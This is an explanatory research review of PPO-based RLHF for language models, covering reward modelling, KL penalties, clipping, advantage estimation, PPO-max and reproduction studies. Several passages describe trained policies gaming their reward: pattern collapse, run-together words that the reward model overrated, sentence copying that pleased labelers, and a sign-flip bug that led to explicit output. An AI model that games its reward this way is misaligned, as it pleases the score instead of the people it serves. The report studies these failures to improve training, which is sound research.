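# Can PPO-based reinforcement learning from human feedback be made a reliable default for alignment?

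## How PPO-based RLHF works and what would count as reliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses people prefer. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, but a model that does this well may still ignore instructions or make things up. RLHF adds a stage in which people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the second model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the first algorithm to do this last step at scale. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still listed it among the most widely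 adopted methods for training language models on a learned reward.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust PPO-based RLHF. Some hold that PPO works reliably when tuned properly. Others find it fragile at scale or needlessly complicated. Still others think the algorithm is fine and the problem is the score it maximises. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a training run stays stable with whether a stable run produces a model that behaves as people want.

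Learning a reward from human comparisons predates its use with PPO and language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and trained the agent on a reward fitted to their choices. They used two older algorithms, A2C and TRPO, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied PPO to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got good results on style with only 5,000 comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against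 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, and found that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also used PPO in 2022, updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human feedback.

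### From human comparisons to a reward

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers written by people. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The later stages all start from the resulting model, called the SFT model.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training loss for imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Imitation also requires somebody to write a good answer, and for many qualities people want in a response, it is much easier to compare two candidates and pick one. Picking is also easier than grading. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10, but found that two good labelers would use the scale differently and that scores drifted as the model changed, so they switched to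 asking which response was best.

A reward model turns those choices into numbers. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a whole response $y$. To connect scores with choices, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one,

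$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

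over all the recorded comparisons. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31, and a pair it ranks wrongly by one point costs 1.31, so the scores shift toward agreement with the labelers.

The derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula shows what it assumes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person who perceives the true reward of each option plus some random noise. If the noise is independent for each option and has a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Applied to a pool of labelers, this model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale, which doesn't describe two groups who want different things very well. Disagreement is also common. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

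The data also can't determine the scores' absolute values, only the differences between them, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same. A score of 4.5 therefore means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

### The objective: reward minus drift

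In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If it were trained on the score alone, the policy could drift into text unlike anything the labelers judged, where the reward model's scores are close to meaningless. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for positive sentiment with no penalty for drift, it continued one story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

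The usual remedy is to subtract a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The average of the log term over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty.

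Suppose a response has a score of 4.5 and a log-probability ratio of 10, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, so the penalised reward is 4.0. A log ratio of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact response, though over 50 tokens that is an average rise of only about 22% per token. A rival response with a lower score of 4.2 and a log ratio of only 2 has a higher penalised reward of 4.1.

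Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those in the reward model's training data.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given reward model, reference model and $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula for the ideal policy doesn't involve PPO, so any perfect optimiser would reach the same policy, with the same faults. When $\beta$ is small, that policy is very sensitive to differences in score. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two responses and one of them scores a point higher. At $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring one $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as often. If the reward model gave that extra point by mistake, a better optimiser makes the outcome worse.

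Computing $\pi^*$ directly is infeasible for real tasks because it would require listing every possible response. But Ziegler and colleagues estimated its reward in a small case, using a 124-million-parameter model and a known sentiment score, by drawing many samples and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but further training closed most of the gap. This check is practical only while the policy stays fairly near the reference model, since beyond that it requires too many samples. Still, it measures PPO purely as an optimiser, which very few later comparisons do.

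### What PPO adds

PPO approaches the target by trial and error. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. PPO makes several passes over each batch (four in the runs of Ziegler and colleagues) before discarding it and sampling a new one.

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each batch, but making several passes over it is risky. After the first update, the batch no longer comes from the current policy, and the estimate of which direction increases the reward becomes less reliable with each step. Schulman and colleagues report that taking repeated steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient method often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

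Their fix works on the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the batch:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each token also has an advantage, $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better it was than expected. PPO maximises the average of

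$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically around 0.2.

Say a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it and has probability 0.13 after a few updates. The ratio is 1.3, and clipping cuts it to 1.2. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4, which stays the same if the probability rises further, so this term no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and PPO takes the unclipped −2.6. The policy has made a bad token more likely, and the objective still pushes its probability down at full strength. Clipping applies to a bad token only after its probability has fallen far enough. At 0.07, the terms are −1.4 and −1.6, PPO takes the clipped −1.6, and the term stops pushing the probability down.

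Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond the clipping range, but it does not cap the ratio. All tokens share the same network weights, so an update that helps one token can carry another's ratio far past 1.2. Clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the current round, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. Even if every round makes only a small change, the policy can therefore end up far from the reference model after a thousand rounds of clipped updates.

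PPO still needs a source for the advantages. The reward model gives one score for the whole response, and its outputs partway through don't help. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) lists those outputs for one short summary. Most were between −4 and −7, but the output on the token that ends the text was 0.65. Training used only the output at the end, so the earlier ones don't measure the quality of the text so far.

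PPO therefore trains another network, the value model or critic, to predict from each point in the response what the final reward will be. Stiennon and colleagues start theirs from the reward model's weights and keep it separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network can damage the policy early in training. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction before token $t$. The surprise at each token is

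$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is whatever reward arrives at that token (zero until the end, apart from the token's share of the KL penalty) and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which Stiennon and colleagues set to 1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the surprises from the current token onward, with weights that shrink at a rate set by $\lambda$:

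$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

For example, suppose a three-token response has a final penalised reward of 4.0, all of which, for simplicity, arrives at the end. The value model predicts 2.0 before the first token, 3.0 after it and 2.5 after the second, so the surprises are +1.0, −0.5 and +1.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the second token's advantage is $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0$, which equals the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is +0.25, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is −0.5. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

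The best choice of $\lambda$ depends on how good the value model is. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimates are correct on average even if the value model is poor, but they are noisy because each token gets credit or blame for chance variation in the tokens after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimates are less noisy, but any error in the value model directly affects the update. According to the 2015 paper, this bias is the worse problem because collecting more samples doesn't reduce it. Values in between trade noise against bias. GAE was originally tested on simulated walking robots, and researchers disagree about how well the compromise carries over to responses of thousands of tokens.

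A PPO run uses four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. It trains the first two and keeps the other two frozen. Zheng and colleagues say that coordinating all four is one reason the method is hard to scale. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, the policy, value model and reward model were all the same size, and reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days. Huang and colleagues, working at a similar size on eight H100 GPUs, had to move the reference and reward models to CPU memory.

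### Four things "robust" can mean

The 2017 PPO paper defines a robust method as one that succeeds on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. A clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82. Ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70, so the exact value was not critical. With no clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot performing much worse than a random policy.

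That is good evidence that clipping matters on those tasks. But the policies were tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the simulator supplied the true reward. With a large language model and a learned reward, there are at least four properties that people might have in mind:

1. Runs do not collapse, meaning that output quality does not fall suddenly or for good during training.
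2. Results repeat across random seeds and across reasonable changes of settings, model size or data.
3. True quality rises when the reward model's score rises.
4. Good behaviour holds in situations unlike those in training.

PPO's designers can fairly be held responsible for whether a training run avoids collapse and gives repeatable results. Whether the resulting model's quality tracks its reward score, and whether its behaviour generalises, depend at least as much on the human comparisons and the reward model as on PPO. How hard PPO optimises the score also affects the model's quality.

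A run can avoid collapse and still be hard to repeat. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, they had to adjust $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance so that the runs would be comparable. The variation also limited what they could conclude. On Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which they attributed to noise. Repeating runs is expensive when people have to judge the results, but the single successful run that many papers report is weak evidence of repeatability. The later study by Huang and colleagues tests repeatability better because it used four seeds at each of three model sizes, kept the same learning rate throughout, and included the failed runs.

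Training can be stable and optimise its objective well, yet still produce a terrible model. A clear example was an accident during the same 2019 project, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while being trained towards the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output".

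A milder version of this can happen without a bug. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties against an early reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, human preference fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. A training curve that shows only the reward will not reveal this overoptimisation.

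"True quality" also needs a judge, which makes it the hardest of the four properties to test. The 2019 summarisation policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, so true quality had gone up in the judgement of the people who supplied the training data. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so that the policy had learned to please the labelers without learning to summarise as the researchers intended.

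Early results on new situations were encouraging but narrow. The policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. They also found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, despite seeing very few of either. These tests changed the topic or the judge, but none put the model in a situation where behaving badly would earn more reward, which is the kind of novelty that worries safety researchers most.

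### What "default" means, and what counts as PPO

A default is the method to use when there is no special reason to use another. OpenAI used the word this way when it released PPO in 2017, saying it had become the company's default reinforcement learning algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance". A default has to work acceptably for ordinary users, at a reasonable cost, on problems its designers did not tune it for, but it does not have to be the best method for every task.

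Whether PPO should be the default depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so robustness alone does not settle the matter. A simpler method that does equally well could replace PPO even if PPO is robust in all four ways, and a rather fragile PPO could remain the default if the alternatives are worse. "For alignment" sets a higher standard because the properties of the finished model count as well as those of the training run. But the phrase is also limited in scope. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, not with human values in general.

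The name "PPO" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, PPO combines clipping, a value model, and an advantage for each token. The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper has this form, and so do the RLHF systems that made PPO's reputation. In the broad sense, PPO is any method that reuses a batch for several updates while limiting how much the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues give some support to this sense too, because they present PPO as a family of methods and include a version that replaces clipping with a KL penalty. The clipped formula also doesn't depend on how the advantage was obtained.

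The definition of PPO matters because some of its main rivals are borderline cases. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipping but drops the value model, and calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The case for dropping the value model starts from a simplification that Liu and colleagues describe as common in RLHF, which treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action with one reward. There is then no need to predict the reward partway through a response. GRPO's successes are evidence that PPO is a sound default if GRPO counts as PPO, but otherwise they are evidence that the most resource-intensive part of PPO was unnecessary. People who agree on every experimental result could therefore still disagree about whether PPO is a sound default.

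From here on, this report uses "PPO" in the narrow sense, meaning the full method with its value model, to avoid hiding that disagreement. Methods that keep only the clipping are called by their own names.

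## The case that PPO is reliable once tuned

People who defend PPO accept that runs go wrong, but they say most failures come from a fairly short list of implementation choices, such as how to scale the rewards or how large a batch to use, and that other people have already found choices that work. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO as the standard method for RLHF. It says PPO is stable because it limits how far the policy can move, and that a variant called PPO-max is more stable still.

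The idea that implementation details determine whether PPO works is older than its use on language models. As Zheng and colleagues recount, Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the reward PPO gains may come from small changes in the code and not from the core algorithm. If so, the same details can also make a run fail. A team that concludes from a failed run that PPO is unstable may only have shown that its own code scaled something badly. To test the claim, someone has to watch PPO fail, fix it one change at a time, and see whether the fix also works for other people.

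### How PPO-max stopped a collapse

Zheng and colleagues began with unmodified, or "vanilla", PPO. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese SFT model, and the prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. The reward climbed and the training loss converged, the usual signs of a successful run, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better responses. The policy had learned a few fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, and it used them everywhere. The researchers call this "pattern collapse", and it is a case of overoptimisation.

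Neither the reward curve nor the loss curve could have shown that something was wrong. The reward rises whether the policy is getting better or exploiting a mistake in the scoring. The loss measures how well the networks fit targets computed from those rewards, so it can be low even when the targets are bad.

Three other measurements did change when the policy went wrong:

- **KL divergence** from the reference model rose sharply.
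- **Response length** went up across the board, whatever the prompt.
- **Perplexity** fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own next token: a value of 5 means it is about as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. A steep fall suggests that the policy is writing from a template.

None of these depends on the reward model's scores, which is why Zheng and colleagues recommend watching them instead of the reward. They don't give a threshold for stopping, and one would be hard to set because every configuration they tried, including the stable ones, showed similar early shifts in length and perplexity. These two measures indicate trouble only by how far they move later in training. The distribution of rewards was another sign, since it kept its shape while training was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse.

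The first repair was to the rewards themselves. Before using a score $r$, PPO-max subtracts the average score so far, divides by the standard deviation, and cuts off anything extreme:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Suppose scores have averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and $\delta$ is 1. A response that scores 14 is three standard deviations above average, but after clipping it counts the same as a response that scores 6, so the policy gains nothing extra from finding an outlier that the reward model scores very highly. Dividing by the standard deviation without clipping made no visible difference. With a tight limit of $\delta = 0.3$, the run held steady for a while, but the warning measurements kept drifting upward, so the researchers concluded that it would still collapse with longer training.

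The KL penalty remained effective over long runs. With a coefficient of 0.05, the policy's responses improved a good deal while its KL divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. This differs from earlier experience at Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues saw little effect from a coefficient of 0.001. The only other constraint that Zheng and colleagues found to last as well was an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. They advise against it because changing one threshold by only 10% made their runs fail.

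Changing PPO's clip range had little effect on the results, and clipping did not keep training stable the way the KL penalty did. This slightly weakens the argument that PPO's design makes it reliable, since any reinforcement learning method can use a KL penalty.

The rest of the recipe deals with smaller risks. A value model copied from the reward model has not been trained to predict a score from a partial response, so its first advantage estimates are poor. PPO-max therefore trains the value model alone for a while before updating the policy, which made training steadier. It keeps only a small buffer of stored responses, so that updates use text generated by a policy close to the current one. It also limits the size of each gradient update to reduce the damage from noisy batches, although this made no clear difference in the experiments. Finally, it mixes in some next-token prediction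 on pretraining text. PPO had lowered the model's results on C-Eval, a Chinese exam of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, and the mixing reduced that drop.

Zheng and colleagues found that some of the known tricks for PPO conflict, in particular adjustments to the advantages and to the value model's loss, so adding all of them at once would not have worked. They also advise against combining different ways of rescaling the scores.

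With the full recipe, a run of 10,000 steps stayed stable. On English prompts about harmful topics, annotators preferred the PPO-max model's response 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. On requests for help, the margin was much smaller, 44% to 30%. When GPT-4 judged responses to the prompts about harmful topics, the English SFT model lost to ChatGPT 45% of the time and the PPO-max model lost 24% of the time.

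These comparisons show that the whole package beats supervised fine-tuning, but not how much each fix adds to response quality, because the human evaluation did not include a model trained with vanilla PPO. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than final performance in the PPO stage, and acknowledge that stability "does not necessarily guarantee improved outcomes".

### A reproduction with the failures left in

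The four-seed study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence that PPO's results repeat than one long run would be. It covered models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues. It grew out of an October 2023 project in which they returned to OpenAI's 2019 code to try to match its learning curves and write a checklist of the details that mattered. The 2024 checklist has 25 entries, several of which describe mistakes that would never produce an error message.

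Dropout, for example, is a common training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass. With dropout on, the same weights might give a token a probability of 0.10 on one pass and 0.13 on the next. PPO's probability ratio is then 1.3 even though the weights have not changed, so clipping responds to noise. The noise also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three stages of training.

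Another entry concerns the token that marks the end of a text. Only the reward model's output at that token counts, so a response without one has no meaningful score. The code still returns a number, and a policy can learn to maximize it. To prevent this, the recipe lets the policy write up to 53 tokens, cuts the response at the end-of-text token, and gives any response that lacks one a fixed score of −1. This also discourages rambling. But −1 is a penalty only if finished summaries tend to score higher. It makes sense here because the recipe shifts the reward model's scores so that human summaries average 0. Without that shift, a score of −1 could reward the policy for never finishing.

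A related mistake happens earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. Many programs also use the end-of-text token as padding to bring all the examples in a batch to the same length. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the real endings too, and the model never learns to stop. PPO then starts from this model, and the overlong outputs look like a problem with PPO.

With these details in place, one learning rate ($3 \times 10^{-6}$) worked for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Win rates rose with model size, and both larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, which could have raised their win rates, so Huang and colleagues also compared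 summaries of similar length. PPO still did better at every length.

This is fairly strong evidence that PPO gives repeatable results. However, the reproduction needed no hyperparameter search partly because OpenAI had already done one on the same task. Apart from the learning rate, the reproduction's PPO settings closely follow those of Stiennon and colleagues, who had run separate searches for each stage of training.

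Two runs at the smallest size also went badly wrong. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of the policies ran its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet both runs earned a higher penalised reward than the others, so, as Huang and colleagues remark, there was nothing wrong with them as optimisation. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty subtracted only about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the reward model scored the strange text highly enough to more than offset this.

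A defender of PPO can fairly blame the reward model. On pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. But the usual check, accuracy against human labels, would not have revealed so large a gap, since the small reward model scored 63% and the largest 69%. The reward model also cannot be the whole explanation if other seeds at the same size, with a similar reward model, avoided the problem. A team that tracked only the reward would have picked these two runs as its best, but KL divergence did reveal the failures, which supports the advice from Zheng and colleagues about what to monitor.

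### Where tuning makes the difference

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much tuning can change PPO's results by adding three changes to a baseline, one after another. They were mainly comparing PPO with DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, but the ablation is useful on its own. The baseline already used generalised advantage estimation, limited how much the value model could change, and had a batch size of 64.

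The first change was advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second was a much larger batch (512 is the default in the other experiments). The last was to update the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the policy's past weights, so that the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model.

They tried this on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model and on programming problems from the APPS benchmark with a 34-billion-parameter model. The dialogue figure is the average score from a separate reward model not used in training. The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved.

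| Training | Dialogue score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On programming, baseline PPO training left the model solving fewer than half as many introductory problems as before. With all three changes, the trained model clearly outperformed the original. On dialogue, baseline PPO already produced nearly all of the gain, and tuning added 0.012.

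Xu and colleagues say that the large batch brought the most significant benefit, but on the introductory problems the biggest jump, 20 points, came from advantage normalisation. The two statements are easier to reconcile if recovering lost performance is counted separately from improving on the SFT model. Normalisation brought PPO almost exactly back to the SFT model's level, and the larger batch and the moving reference model produced the improvement beyond that. The order of the changes may also matter, because each change could fix only the problems that the earlier ones had left.

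The reward probably explains much of the contrast between the two tasks. In dialogue, a learned reward model gives every response a graded score. In programming, Xu and colleagues used a verifiable reward of 10 if the program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. If 2% of the policy's attempts pass, a batch of 64 attempts will contain no successes about 27% of the time, and PPO learns nothing useful from such a batch. A batch of 512 will almost always contain at least one success. A reward that is usually 0 and occasionally 10 also makes the raw advantages vary widely in size, which normalisation corrects.

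This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The programming runs also used a larger model and allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 256 for dialogue, and any of these differences could have made PPO harder to run. Tuning may in fact have improved the dialogue model in ways that the separate reward model didn't detect.

If the explanation is right, it only partly helps PPO's defenders. PPO hardly needed tuning on the task closest to ordinary RLHF, which supports their case. But the only evidence of quality at each step on that task was another learned score, which can miss failures like pattern collapse. On programming, where tests measure success directly, untuned PPO made the model much worse.

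The moving reference model also shows that good tuning depends on the kind of reward. PPO-max relies on a strong penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which suits a learned reward. When tests supply the reward, drift is less dangerous, and a fixed reference mostly limits how much the policy can improve. Xu and colleagues similarly say that a policy tied to the SFT model may do worse on hard tasks.

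Xu and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient. The dialogue score was 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 at a coefficient of 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1, and 0.629 at 0.2. The score changed little between 0 and 0.1, which is encouraging because it means the coefficient doesn't have to be exact, but the drop at 0.2 shows that doubling it can still hurt. The good result with no penalty seems at odds with the finding that the KL penalty was critical for PPO-max. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint did best on validation data, so their results show how good PPO can get during a run but not whether the run would have stayed stable.

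The tuned recipe also did not help at every model size. With a 7-billion-parameter code model, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%. PPO gained about 3 percentage points at 13 billion parameters and about 6 at 34 billion.

### Whether the settings transfer

Open-source software now implements much of this advice. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training framework whose stabilising tricks overlap heavily with those of PPO-max. The framework normalises the rewards, adds a pretraining loss, and freezes the policy at first while the value model trains. It also normalises the advantages, as in Xu and colleagues' recipe. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the reward rose steadily and the KL divergence stayed stable. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 63.5% of the time on 160 prompts, with a standard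 error of 3.8 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The documentation for the most familiar library, TRL, also cites the checklists. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page lists both write-ups by Huang and colleagues. PPO's standing in the library has slipped, though. The current overview, Hugging Face's *TRL*, marks the PPO trainer as experimental, but not the trainers for GRPO and RLOO, two methods without a value model. The label describes the state of the software, not how well PPO trains, but it will affect which trainer an ordinary user picks first.

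People were still copying earlier PPO settings in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example configuration for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that is very close to the one Huang and colleagues used. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used PPO as a routine tool to test whether later training would undo an earlier change to a model's behaviour. It used a slightly modified standard implementation and trained for about 420 steps on the same kind of dialogue data that Xu and colleagues had used.

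| Recipe | Task | Batch | Policy learning rate | KL coefficient | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chinese dialogue | 128 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Summaries | 512 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, code | 512 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Example code | 128 | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.05 at first | 0.95 |
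| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | Dialogue | 256 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.001 | 1 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 20 and the KL coefficients by a factor of 100. These numbers are hard to compare directly, which weakens the argument that PPO must be forgiving if such different settings all work. The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. If one reward model's scores typically differ by 1 point and another's by 10, a coefficient of 0.05 is ten times as strict with the first. Copying the coefficient to another project without the reward normalisation therefore changes its effect. The recipes agree most on PPO's clip range, which is 0.2 wherever it is reported, but Zheng and colleagues found that this setting matters little.

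Kutalev and Markoff (2024) provide the clearest test of whether PPO-max transfers to other setups in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*. They trained their own 7-billion-parameter model using one part of PPO-max, normalising the rewards with a moving average and standard deviation, and report that training "often diverged suddenly". They got much better results by normalising the advantages in each batch, which Zheng and colleagues had considered and advised against.

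Normalising the advantages caused a problem later in training. Early on, when some responses are much better than others, the advantages might range from −5 to +5. Near the end, when the policy has little left to learn, they might range from −0.01 to +0.01, and most of that is noise. Normalisation rescales both to the same overall size, so the policy keeps taking full-sized steps in what have become random directions. Kutalev and Markoff saw their model slowly deteriorate at this stage, so they tracked several standard benchmarks and stopped training when any of the scores began to fall.

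Even then, the trained model beat the SFT model on some types of task and lost on others in side-by-side comparisons, although its average score from the reward model had clearly risen. Kutalev and Markoff suspect that their reward model, which had learned from other models' responses, was to blame. On most types of task, the reward model did no better than chance at picking the better of two responses from their own SFT model when the better one was shorter.

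This is only a partial replication. The team used one component of PPO-max and, to save memory, trained small add-on modules for three of the four models on top of one shared base. That set-up could have caused the divergence. Still, people normally use a published recipe this way, taking the parts that fit their own system. If PPO-max works only when it is used whole and on a similar model, it shows that PPO can be made stable, but not that PPO is a reliable default. The list of things to check did carry over. Each of these teams had to control the scale of the rewards or the advantages, though they disagreed about how.

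The main objection is that tuned PPO has been shown to give better models only at sizes of 1 to 34 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues say they did not study the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues ran PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, where 1,024 prompts took about 75 minutes on 32 GPUs, but they report only speed, not quality. Within the tested range, larger models gained more from PPO in both summarisation and programming. This trend may continue in models above 34 billion parameters, but none of these studies has checked.

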